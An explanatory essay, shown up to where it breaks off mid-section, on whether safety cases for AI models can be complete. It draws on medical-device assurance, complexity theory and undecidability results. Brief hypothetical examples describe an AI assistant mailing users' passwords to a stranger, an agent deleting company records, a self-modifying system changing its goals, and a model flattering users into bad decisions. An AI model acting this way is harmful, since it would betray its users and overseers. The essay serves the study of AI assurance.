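# Can a safety argument be complete for a system too complex to model?

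## What a safety case is and what it would mean for one to be complete

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The method began in the British nuclear industry in the 1960s, and engineers now also write safety cases for railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and some medical devices. Since 2024, several AI developers have adopted the method for their most capable models. Writing a safety case requires understanding the system well enough to work out how it could go wrong, but an AI model that millions of people can use for almost anything may be too complex for anyone to understand that well. Whether an argument about such a system could be complete depends partly on what a safety case contains and partly on what "complete" means.

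### The parts of a safety case

An infusion pump is a hospital device that feeds drugs or nutrients into a patient's bloodstream at a rate set by a nurse. In *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices*, Weinstock (2011) worked through part of a safety case for one. The top claim, which the rest of the case is meant to support, is that the pump is safe for use on patients. Weinstock supports it by going through the pump's hazards, the ways it could cause harm, such as delivering too much or too little fluid. The causes of delivering too little include a blocked line, faulty calibration and a flat battery.

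Take the battery. The claim that the design deals adequately with a flat battery depends on a caregiver getting a warning in time, and that in turn depends on three smaller claims. The alarm must go off within a set window before the battery dies. It must be loud enough for staff to hear and recognise. And the warning must leave them enough time to plug the pump in. (The window has an early limit as well as a late one, because staff may ignore an alarm that comes too soon.)

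Evidence supports the smallest claims. Weinstock's battery example doesn't go as far as the evidence, but this could include bench tests that time the alarm against real batteries, sound measurements on a working ward, and timed trials with nurses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, names claims, arguments and evidence as the three main elements of a safety case. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that the evidence establishes the claim. The FDA also wants the case to cover who will use the pump and under what conditions, since these can determine whether a safeguard is adequate. In Weinstock's sample requirements, the low-battery alarm sounds when less than 15 minutes of charge remain, which may be plenty on a staffed ward but no use to a patient asleep at home.

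Testing the pump can support a case for its safety, but most of the confidence has to come from reasons for believing that its design works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from aviation, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing the required reliability by testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years.

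Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) names each of these three kinds. A "rebutting" defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, nurses may have stopped noticing alarms because wards are full of beeping machines, which casts doubt on the claim about the pump alarm's audibility. An "undermining" defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable, such as the manufacturer having measured the alarm's loudness in an empty room. An "undercutting" defeater is a reason the conclusion could be false even if every supporting claim is true. The alarm may sound on time, the nurse may hear it, and the warning may be long enough in principle, but the patient still goes without the drug because the nurse is busy resuscitating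 someone else.

The manufacturer could answer this last objection by relaying the alarm to a second nurse and adding results from trials in which someone always reached the pump in time. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording such doubts in a standard form, recommends writing down the rationale for each one, especially when the team dismisses it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning later.

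### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Operators still hold their licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and the licence conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. With the new method, regulators moved from prescribing rules to setting goals, and left operators, who knew their plants best, to explain how they would meet them. Other British industries followed, usually after a disaster of their own: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Weinstock reports that the FDA was the first organisation in the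 United States to encourage the method officially.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is missing, and that industries have adopted them largely because the method seems sensible. A safety case can also do more harm than good. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan with 14 people on board. *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reproduces the findings of the review that followed. The review found, among other faults, that the writers of poor safety cases commonly set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for reasons why it might not be.

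AI developers took up safety cases late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the surge of interest to 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it treats that as an "aspirational north star" for now because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

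Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on the finished model having done nothing bad when the developer tested it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the safety argument.

### Three kinds of completeness

Regulators routinely ask for completeness. An earlier British nuclear guide, ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), quotes the principle that a safety case should be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", and the current guide expects a case to consider all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance*, written for any industry, also includes completeness among its aims. But people can mean at least three different things by "complete", and some are harder to achieve than others.

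Hazard completeness means the developer has identified every way the system could cause serious harm. For the pump, the list of hazards has to include the flat battery, the blocked line and everything else that could badly hurt a patient.

Behaviour completeness is much more demanding. It requires the argument to cover everything the system could do in every situation it could meet, including harmless behaviour. Even for a pump, this would mean covering every sequence of key presses at every battery level and in every software state. Engineers seldom need to go that far, because a safety case can omit harmless behaviour.

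A safety case has argument completeness when its supporting claims together entail the top claim, meaning the top claim must be true if they all are, and when no known defeater remains unanswered. Many safety cases do not aim to meet this standard. *CoDefeater* (2024) observes that their arguments are typically inductive, so the supporting claims make the top claim likely but do not guarantee it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) takes a stricter approach that combines tighter reasoning with a systematic search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) allows a team to answer a defeater without refuting it, by accepting it as a residual doubt, a known risk the team has decided to tolerate. But it counts the case as incomplete until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted.

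A safety case can have argument completeness without hazard completeness. Suppose the pump's safety case makes three supporting claims: the design protects patients from too much fluid, it protects them from too little, and nothing else about the pump could seriously harm them. Together these entail that the pump is safe. If the manufacturer has also answered every objection anyone has raised, the argument is complete, because the definition requires answers only to *known* defeaters. But a pump that delivers the right dose can also push an air bubble into a vein, which can kill the patient. If nobody thought of air bubbles, the third claim is false and the list of hazards is missing one, and rereading the argument will not reveal this.

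No real manufacturer would miss air bubbles, because the FDA's published list of pump hazards includes them. The list is long, ranging from software errors to children and pets tampering with the pump at home. The FDA still tells manufacturers to look for more hazards, and it recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, to show that the search was complete. A confidence case can show that competent people looked carefully, using good methods and the records of past failures, but not that they found every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby write that hazard analysis "is not an exact science".

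For pumps, there are at least years of recalls and complaints to learn from. Feakins and colleagues note that it is not yet clear which hazardous events a safety case for an advanced AI model should identify. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Others cover more, so a model that flatters its users into bad decisions would be a hazard under some frameworks but not others.

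### Complicated systems and complex ones

An airliner, with its vast number of parts, is complex in the everyday sense, but in this debate it is called merely complicated because its designers know what each part does and specified how the parts should interact. They can analyse the whole piece by piece, in large part because they designed it to allow this. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers isolate critical components from the rest of a system, keep them as simple as they can, and limit the routes by which a fault in one place can spread to another.

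A complex system is an open system of many parts whose non-linear interactions produce behaviour not evident from the parts. "Open" means that the system keeps exchanging things with its surroundings, and "non-linear" means that the size of an effect need not match the size of its cause. In motorway traffic, for example, one driver braking a little hard can cause a jam without any accident or roadworks, and examining a single car would not reveal this.

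There are good reasons to place a publicly used AI model in this second group. One reason is that nobody designed its behaviour the way engineers design a pump's. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training examples, in the hope that it will also do well on similar ones. Developers can read every weight but mostly can't explain why the weights produce the behaviour they do. Classical assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and they report that this is considered infeasible for learned components.

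The range of possible inputs is another reason. A nurse gives a pump a handful of settings through a keypad, while a language model accepts any text. If its vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 possible prompts of only ten fragments, and real prompts can run to many thousands. Developers and customers also connect models to tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code. The harm a model can do depends on these tools, which may be added long after the safety case is finished. A model may also work alongside other AI agents whose behaviour its developer does not control.

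The surroundings also change in response to the model. Users learn which phrasings get past a refusal, and businesses reorganise their work around the model. Staff may check its output less than they used to. Habli and colleagues point to workplaces where people do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system, which weakens the human oversight that the safety argument may have assumed.

In open-ended deployment, the tasks, users, tools and surroundings are not fixed in advance. A pump is at the other extreme, because the FDA wants its manufacturer to specify the environment, the route into the body and the patients it will treat. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier models have mostly covered a model's capabilities in isolation from any particular deployment. A safety case, however, is supposed to cover a stated use in a stated setting, and open-ended deployment leaves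 both largely unstated.

The complexity of a model is distinct from the complexity of its setting. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the task and its environment, the data and the model as separate dimensions of complexity, each a matter of degree. A large neural network that classifies photographs of bolts on a conveyor belt as "good" or "bad" is complex inside, but it can do very little. A ten-line trading program is easy to read, but nobody can foresee everything that will happen when it runs alongside thousands of other traders in a falling market. An AI agent in open-ended deployment has both kinds of complexity. A developer can reduce the complexity of the setting by restricting where and how people use a system, but this doesn't make the model itself easier to understand.

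### The question and four answers

There are four main answers to whether a safety argument can be complete, in any of these three senses, for a system too complex to model. The first is that it cannot, because complex systems are incompressible, meaning that they have no complete description much shorter than themselves, so any argument that people could write down and check must leave something out. The second is that it can, as long as its top claim is limited, for instance to one kind of harm or one restricted use. The third is to base assurance mainly on monitoring, which means observing the system in use for signs of failure or of broken assumptions, and on resilience, the capacity to absorb, recover from and adapt to failures, including unforeseen ones. The fourth is that developers should not build a system they cannot show to be safe.

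## The argument that complex systems cannot be fully modelled

Before engineers can argue that a system is safe, they have to describe what it does. Some people think a safety case for a complex system can never be complete, because any description of the system will leave something out and nobody can know beforehand whether the missing part matters. Paul Cilliers, a South African philosopher who had worked as an engineer for more than a decade, gave an influential version of this argument in his 1998 book *Complexity and Postmodernism* and restated it in *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* (2002). He mostly had brains, languages and societies in mind, but his reasoning is general enough to cover an AI model in open-ended deployment.

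### Cilliers's argument, step by step

Complex systems are open, so nobody can fully understand one without also understanding its surroundings. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes for the doctor on the next shift. The quality of the summaries depends on how staff write the notes, which depends on staffing, training, the hospital's record-keeping software and much else. These surroundings are themselves complex.

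The parts also affect one another non-linearly and through feedback. Doctors who find the summaries good may start writing hastier notes, which make the next summaries worse. A bad summary may lead someone to order an unnecessary test, which adds notes to the file.

Any model of all this has to be simpler than the hospital. Cilliers (2005) points out in *Complexity, Deconstruction and Relativism* that a model with nothing left out would repeat the system and be just as hard to understand. The hospital's safety team therefore has to choose what to model, and might include the accuracy of the summaries but leave out any change in how doctors write.

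An engineer calculating how long a dropped spanner takes to reach the ground can ignore air resistance, because she can estimate the error and it is small. In a complex system, whatever the model leaves out still interacts with the parts it includes, and because the interactions are non-linear, a small omission can have a large effect. The modeller can't work out the size of that effect from the model, since the model doesn't contain the missing part. Cilliers writes that "we cannot calculate what it is that escapes our grasp". An omission that is harmless at first may also become harmful, because the system and its surroundings keep changing.

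Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, apply this reasoning to accidents. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA staff had gradually begun treating strikes by falling foam as a maintenance issue instead of a flight-safety risk. They were short of money and under pressure to launch on time, and maintenance issues took less paperwork to clear. The decision resembled tens of thousands of others that NASA made between flights, and it probably looked reasonable to the people involved. Dekker and colleagues conclude that decision makers in complex systems can assess the probability of an outcome but cannot be certain of it.

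Non-linearity alone does not make every omission dangerous. A thermostat is non-linear, because the heating is either on or off, yet it keeps a room within a couple of degrees of its setting. Cilliers himself describes complex systems as mostly robust, which suggests that many of the details a modeller ignores have little effect on them. His argument requires only that the modeller often can't tell in advance which omissions are harmless.

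### What Cilliers does not claim

Cilliers writes that computational and mathematical models are "doing wonderful things", and he expects more progress, even in the human sciences. He thinks people can make clear, testable statements about complex systems, as long as they admit that the statements hold within a chosen framework and may need revising. He holds that knowledge of these systems is limited, but that some descriptions are still better than others.

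He also denies that complex systems are mysterious. In *Knowledge, Complexity, and Understanding* (2000), he calls the obstacles to understanding them practical, not metaphysical. People have finite time and means, so they have to simplify to understand anything at all. They can extend their understanding, but it will always have limits.

One objection is that Cilliers contradicts himself, because his claim that nobody can have complete knowledge of complex systems itself sounds complete and final. He replies that this test for contradiction favours the wrong claims, since "When I am rational I will always be right" passes easily and most modest statements fail. A simpler reply is that we can know a model leaves things out without having a complete model.

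Cilliers's distinction between boundaries and limits is useful for safety cases. People can see both sides of a boundary, but only their own side of a limit. A developer who writes that a safety case does not cover use by children has drawn a boundary, and a reviewer can ask whether children will use the product anyway. A hazard that nobody has thought of lies beyond a limit, so it will not be in the safety case. Cilliers thinks that deciding how to act despite such ignorance is a matter of ethics, since no calculation can settle it. Whoever chose what to leave out is responsible for that choice.

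### No short description

"Complex systems are incompressible" can mean several things, and people who use the phrase often don't distinguish between them. The most precise meaning comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of digits.

A very short program can produce a string of a million binary digits that repeats 01 throughout, by printing "01" half a million times. A million digits from tossing a coin almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that produces them has to contain more or less the whole string. Nearly all long strings are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million binary digits have a program that is more than ten digits shorter than the string itself.

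This kind of incompressibility would threaten behaviour completeness. Everything a system would do in every situation could be written out as one enormous string. If that string has no short description, an argument that accounts for every response must be about as long as the string, which is too long for any reviewer to read.

A safety argument could still cover every hazard of a system that cannot be fully modelled. The coin-toss string has no short description, but we can easily make a short, true statement about it, such as that it contains no 2s. If a 2 were the only possible hazard, that statement would be enough to show that the string is safe.

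Kolmogorov's measure also fits poorly with what complexity theorists care about. It gives its highest scores to random strings, but according to a Santa Fe Institute lecture, the measure doesn't match what people mean by "complex" when it is applied to a list of random numbers. Cilliers warns against confusing complexity with noise. He thinks complex systems have structure, and structure is what allows a program to be shorter than its output. A brain or an economy should therefore be compressible to some extent, even if the shortest full description is still far too long to use.

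Richardson, Cilliers and Lissack argue in *Complexity Science* (2001) that a model that captured every present and future behaviour of a complex system would have to be at least as complex as the system, because something outside the model's boundary will always affect the system at some time. Their argument is about the system's openness and has little to do with the length of programs.

### No shortcut to the future

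Some systems have very short descriptions but are still hard to predict. A savings account with a fixed interest rate is easy to predict because one formula gives the balance in a hundred years without calculating the years in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. The only way to find a later state of such a system is to run through every step.

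Wolfram's standard example is a pattern of black and white squares. The top row is white except for one black square in the middle. A computer draws each new row beneath the last, choosing the colour of each square based on the three nearest squares in the row above. The rule Wolfram numbered 30 is a table with eight entries, one for each way of colouring those three squares. Yet the colours down the middle column look random. Wolfram conjectured that anyone who wants the colour of the middle square in the millionth row has to compute the rows before it.

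That square is hard to predict even though the eight entries and the starting row are enough to describe the whole pattern. The coin-toss string has no short description, but if someone prints it in a book, it is easy to predict what the page will look like tomorrow.

Heylighen (1993) argues in *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* that a model used to control a system must be simpler than the system itself. Otherwise it would take as long to run as the real events and could not be used to predict them in time. If a system is computationally irreducible, there may be no simpler model that produces the same results.

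For a safety case, this again threatens behaviour completeness, as well as hazard completeness when a harm appears only after many steps. Consider an AI agent that works on a company's accounts for a week. To learn whether it will delete important records on the fifth day, a developer may have to run it for five days' worth of steps. A faster computer or a simulated company would help, but the agent's later steps depend on the emails, files and web pages it meets, and the real ones do not exist before deployment.

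We can still predict some features of an irreducible system without running it. In Wolfram's pattern, black can spread by only one square to each side per row, so every square farther out than that must be white.

### No boundary except a chosen one

Cilliers also argues that the modeller partly chooses where the boundary of a complex system lies. The system's own activity helps to form the boundary, so it is not arbitrary, but it is also "a product of the strategy of description" (quoted in RealKM's *Boundaries of systems*). Richardson and colleagues go further and say that the boundaries decision makers draw depend more on their need for a bounded description than on the system.

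In an accident at Taipei's airport, for example, a Singapore Airlines crew tried to take off in very bad weather from a closed runway. Dekker and colleagues note that a critical taxiway light had burnt out, and an investigator could stop there. A wider account would include the airport's deficient lighting and signs. A still wider one would include Taiwan's decades-old dispute with China, which kept it out of the United Nations and therefore outside the formal reach of the UN body that sets international rules for airport design. Each account is accurate, but an analyst who limited the system to the airfield would not have listed Taiwan's diplomatic status as a hazard.

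An AI developer faces the same choice of what to count as the system, which could be the network alone, the network with its filters and tools, or all of that together with its users. If the boundary excludes users, their growing habit of accepting answers without checking does not count as a hazard of the system, but including them requires the developer to describe people, which mathematical models do badly. According to i2Insights' *restricted and general complexity* (2026), such models have to severely restrict the diversity of human actors and their ability to learn.

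The chosen boundary mainly puts hazard completeness at risk, because a hazard can come from something the developer left outside it. The developer can still achieve argument completeness, in a formal sense, by adding a supporting claim that nothing outside the boundary could cause serious harm. The supporting claims then entail the top claim, but the added claim may be false, as it was for the infusion pump and the air bubble.

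This meaning of "incompressible" weakens a safety case more than the other two, because a developer can often manage without behaviour completeness, but missing a serious hazard is much worse.

### A neural network is its own exact description

A trained neural network, taken by itself, is a poor example of a system without a complete description, because its developer already has one. The file of weights and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them reproduce every answer the network would give, as long as the developer also fixes the random choices that a language model makes between likely words. Nobody has anything like this for a brain or an economy.

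In Kolmogorov's sense, the file of weights is a very short description of the network's behaviour. A large network might have a trillion (10^12) weights, whereas there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten word fragments.

Developers lack a description of the system that they can understand. Cilliers wrote in 2000 that people could build richly connected network models, but that large ones would be extremely difficult to train and that it would be hard to figure out what was happening inside them. Training has been less difficult than he expected, but it is still hard to figure out what happens inside large networks. He also held that people have to interpret a complex model before they learn anything from it, and that interpreting it means simplifying it. If a researcher explains a network by saying that one group of its parts detects requests for dangerous information, that explanation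 is a simpler model of the network, and some of what it leaves out may matter.

The file also contains nothing about who will use the network, what they will ask, or which tools someone will connect to it next year. So even a developer who understood every weight would still have to describe the surroundings. (Theorems about verification set a further limit on what anyone can prove about a program, even with the code in front of them.)

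Spurrett (1999), reviewing Cilliers's book, raised the related puzzle of how a complex system can exist inside a merely complicated one. Cilliers counts neural networks as complex, but Spurrett's old laptop could run one, and by Cilliers's criteria the laptop was merely complicated, because it followed fixed rules throughout. Spurrett allowed that he might be missing something, but he thought the case implied that a system could be complex at one level of description and merely complicated at another.

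### Is the complexity only in the description?

The philosopher Lee McIntyre had already turned this thought into an objection. McIntyre (1997), in *Complexity*, distinguishes limits that reality imposes from limits in our knowledge of reality. In a later version of the paper, which Cilliers quotes at length, McIntyre argues that a system is complex only as someone describes it, so that complexity is "derivative rather than inherent". A system that looks impossible to understand under one description might show simple regularities under another. On this view, no fundamental limit would restrict how well people could understand the system, and the job of science is to look for the better description.

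The digits of pi show how this can happen. They look random, and someone who saw a million of them without recognising the number might well conclude that the string was incompressible, yet a program of a few lines can print them all. People usually cannot settle such a question by proof either. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind has a threshold, and that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity is above it. For something as large as an economy or a neural network, probably no one can prove that no short description exists.

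Cilliers agrees that the objection takes some of the mystery out of complexity, and that the world does not depend on how people describe it. But he thinks two of McIntyre's views conflict. McIntyre separates descriptions sharply from the world and treats them as tools, of which there are infinitely many, yet he also wants science to be about the world as it is. Cilliers replies that the sharp separation fails because anyone trying to understand something deals with the thing and its description at the same time.

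This reply is not very satisfying, because a better description might still turn up even if the line between the world and our descriptions is blurred. Cilliers gives a stronger answer elsewhere in his work, arguing that every description divides a system up in its own way and includes only some of its features. A new description may show regularities that the old one hid, but it will also leave things out. Coarse-graining, for instance, replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only chosen features. Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure is a very successful example, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know where a particular molecule is.

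McIntyre's objection therefore weakens the claim that complete understanding is impossible in principle, though it gives today's developers little help. A safety case has to rest on descriptions that people already have, and the possibility of finding a better one is not evidence that a system is safe. But the objection does change what developers should look for. They need a description that keeps whatever leads to serious harm, and it can leave out the rest. Researchers have to find out by trying whether such a description exists for a given AI system.

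### Can Cilliers prefer one kind of model?

In his 1998 book, Cilliers argued that neural networks model complex systems better than lists of explicit rules do. According to Van Der Merwe's *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity* (2021), he liked networks because they have no central controller, learn from examples and cope with contradictory information, whereas rule-based models are brittle. Van Der Merwe finds this inconsistent. If every model distorts its subject and depends on a chosen perspective, Cilliers has no basis for calling one kind simply superior. A neural network is also much simpler than a brain, so it too must leave out something vital.

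Van Der Merwe considers three ways Cilliers could respond to the contradiction and rejects all of them. Cilliers could say that networks are only the best models by current scientific standards, but Van Der Merwe thinks this would leave physics no better founded than astrology. He could keep networks for problems that can be solved with clever techniques and be sceptical only about the rest, but such firm divisions conflict with his own philosophy. Or he could accept the contradiction, but he would then risk giving up any standard for what counts as knowledge.

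The first of these rejections seems too quick, because a model can be better than its rivals without being complete or final. Cilliers said in 2005 that not all descriptions are equally good. In a 2001 paper, Cilliers concluded that network models resemble complex systems in structure but have the same limitations as every other model of them. Van Der Merwe is right that Cilliers sometimes claims more for networks in the 1998 book than this conclusion allows. But the criticism does not refute the main argument, which would apply to neural networks even if Cilliers had never recommended them.

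Cilliers wrote that a trained neural network solves its problem through patterns of weights, and that no abstract procedure is available to describe how. He recommended networks for this reason, since he thought brains and languages were like that too. The same feature is the main difficulty for someone who has to argue that a network is safe.

### Where the argument stops

Cilliers's followers distinguish sharply between complicated and complex systems. In *General complexity* (2018), Woermann, Human and Preiser say that people can solve complicated problems but can only transform or modify complex ones, and they treat this as a difference of type, not degree. If they are right, complete safety cases might be possible for complicated systems but impossible for complex ones.

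The line between complicated and complex systems is hard to draw in practice. According to Dekker and colleagues, even the jet airliner, the usual example of a merely complicated system, becomes complex once airlines operate it with tired crews, differing cultures and procedures that drift over time. By this reasoning, an infusion pump on a busy ward would also be complex. Van der Merwe (2023) argues in *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction* that supposedly complicated systems turn out to be complex when examined closely, and that complexity comes in degrees.

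If so, Cilliers's argument applies to every safety case ever written. The pump's safety case also leaves things out, and no one can be sure that none of the omissions will kill a patient. Regulators accept it anyway, partly because they have learned from years of recalls and complaints which omissions tend to matter. Developers of advanced AI have a much shorter record, and the systems and their uses change faster than the record grows. This is a good reason to expect bigger gaps in an AI safety case than in a pump's, but we can't use Cilliers's argument to measure how much bigger.

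## What mathematical impossibility results show about verifying AI

Cilliers's argument is about descriptions of open systems such as hospitals and economies. A separate line of argument starts from mathematical theorems showing that certain checking tasks are impossible even for someone who has the complete code. Several recent papers apply these theorems to AI. The theorems are correct, but some of the papers draw conclusions that don't follow from them.

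### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no verifier can correctly label every program "safe" or "unsafe" from its code in a finite time. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as the property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. Whether a program has such a property is undecidable, which means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

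*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) sketches a proof that uses a program designed to make the verifier fail. Suppose a verifier could correctly label any program "safe" or "unsafe", and an email assistant contained a copy of it. The assistant runs the verifier on its own code, which a program can obtain by a standard trick. If the verifier outputs "safe", the assistant emails the user's passwords to a stranger. If it outputs "unsafe", the assistant sends a birthday greeting and stops. Both outputs are wrong, so no such verifier can exist.

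Another proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this to whether an AI system will keep its goal forever. For every program, they imagine an AI system that runs the program in the background and switches to a different goal if the program ever stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such systems keep their goals could also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The proof only works for a class of systems that includes all of these, so it does not cover a developer who verifies only much simpler systems.

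*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, concludes that guarantees from automated code review or from verifying "aligned" AI "can never be total". This is true of a verifier that has to handle arbitrary programs, but Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program. For example, we can run the verifier on the email assistant's code, see the output "safe", and infer that the assistant will send the passwords. A second verifier could include a special rule to classify this assistant correctly, but some other program would defeat that verifier.

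Programmers can also write programs in a way that makes them easy to check. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program it can't show to be free of certain mistakes, such as adding a number to a name. The checker also rejects some programs that would have run correctly, and the programmer rewrites them. Engineers have gone much further and produced machine-checked proofs about real software.

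### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build safety into an AI system's design instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They propose starting with a few operations that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3, which is not a valid probability. If the designer adds a last step that changes any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, the final output will always be between 0 and 1.

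Their main proposal is that every AI system should be guaranteed to stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, because it consists of a fixed number of simple calculations. An agent that runs a network in a loop may run forever, so they would add a counter that eventually forces it to stop. A "judge" program can then examine each output before release and replace any bad one with a harmless standard response. Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying such a system, because someone could in principle run it on every possible input and check the results.

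In practice there are far too many inputs to check. Melo and colleagues suggest a tractable limit of around 2^80, but a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to get through that many. The 10^50 possible prompts of ten word fragments come to about 2^166. The judge program is more practical, but somebody has to write a program that recognises every harmful output. Melo and colleagues say that this would be the main difficulty, and that making a safety question decidable does not make the system safe. For example, an agent with a one-hour limit can still delete a company's records in the first minute.

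Rice's theorem and the other results here start from an existing definition of "safe". They therefore have little to do with whether a safety argument has identified every hazard. For example, a proof about the infusion pump's dose would not reveal the danger of air bubbles.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop does not solve the problem of verifying alignment. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any single finite system is safe, but the search can take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10^44 positions.

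There is also no algorithm that can decide, for every safety requirement, whether it holds across all finite hardware configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which shows that no procedure can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any program, a logician can write a statement that describes its run step by step and is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. A procedure that could identify which of these statements are true in some finite structure would therefore also identify which programs halt.

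A safety case covers a specified system, so it rarely needs a guarantee for all possible hardware. Gumbau Mezquita thinks advanced AI does need one, because a system that rewrites itself might end up in any possible hardware configuration.

The paper's theorem about self-modification treats it as a rule that turns each program into a successor. If two programs behave identically, their successors must too. The rule must also meet some technical conditions, including that it makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves this by observing that keeping the same status is itself a behavioural property, because it depends only on how the present program behaves. Some programs have this property and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

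Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This does not follow from the theorem, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every possible input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and we know this without any calculation, even when the current version is safe. The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can always tell whether the *current* version is safe.

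With other modification rules, the conclusion is true. Suppose a program's safety depends only on its answer to question 1, and its successor answers question 1 the way the current version answers question 2. Then we can't infer from the current version's safety whether the next version is safe. No algorithm can work out the answer to question 2 for every program, since some programs never finish computing it.

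Whether a safety proof covers later versions of a system therefore depends on which changes the system can make. If an assistant can only add words to its spelling dictionary, its behaviour changes with every update, but a single proof that dictionary entries cannot trigger a payment covers all later versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some of its capacity to improve itself.

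The paper also argues that for every practical verifier there is a changing system that fools it at every stage. If a verifier only checks outputs on a finite list of inputs, we can construct a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way, because it can't inspect infinitely many cases. But a verifier can also read the code. If a program's only instruction is to print 0, we know what it will do for every input without running it.

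### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's theorem, that axioms cannot prove any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity to be above a certain limit, applies to any sound theory, meaning one that proves only true statements. (The theory must also be one whose proofs a program can list, as is the case for the usual axioms of mathematics.)

Chaitin's proof in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* uses a machine that goes through every finite sequence of symbols in order and checks whether it is a proof. Suppose we write a program that does this to look for a proof that some particular string has a complexity above 2,000 bits, and that the program is 1,000 bits long, including the theory's axioms and the number 2,000. If it finds such a proof, it prints the string and stops. But then the string would have a 1,000-bit program, so its complexity would be at most 1,000 bits. The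 theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do, so no such proof exists and the search never ends.

Looking for even more complex strings doesn't help. The number 2,000 takes 11 binary digits to write and a million takes 20, so a program that looks for strings of complexity above a million needs to be only about nine bits longer than one that looks for strings of complexity above 2,000.

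According to nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, the theory may be able to prove that all but finitely many strings lie above the limit, yet be unable to prove this for any particular string. In *Surprises in Logic*, Baez (2016) describes the limit as "surprisingly low".

### Does complexity prevent certification?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses Chaitin's argument to claim that AI verification has a fundamental limit. Hasan represents each interaction with an AI system as a string x, made up of the input, the output and the policy the output must follow. For a self-driving car, x might contain the sensor readings, the decision to brake and a rule about stopping distances.

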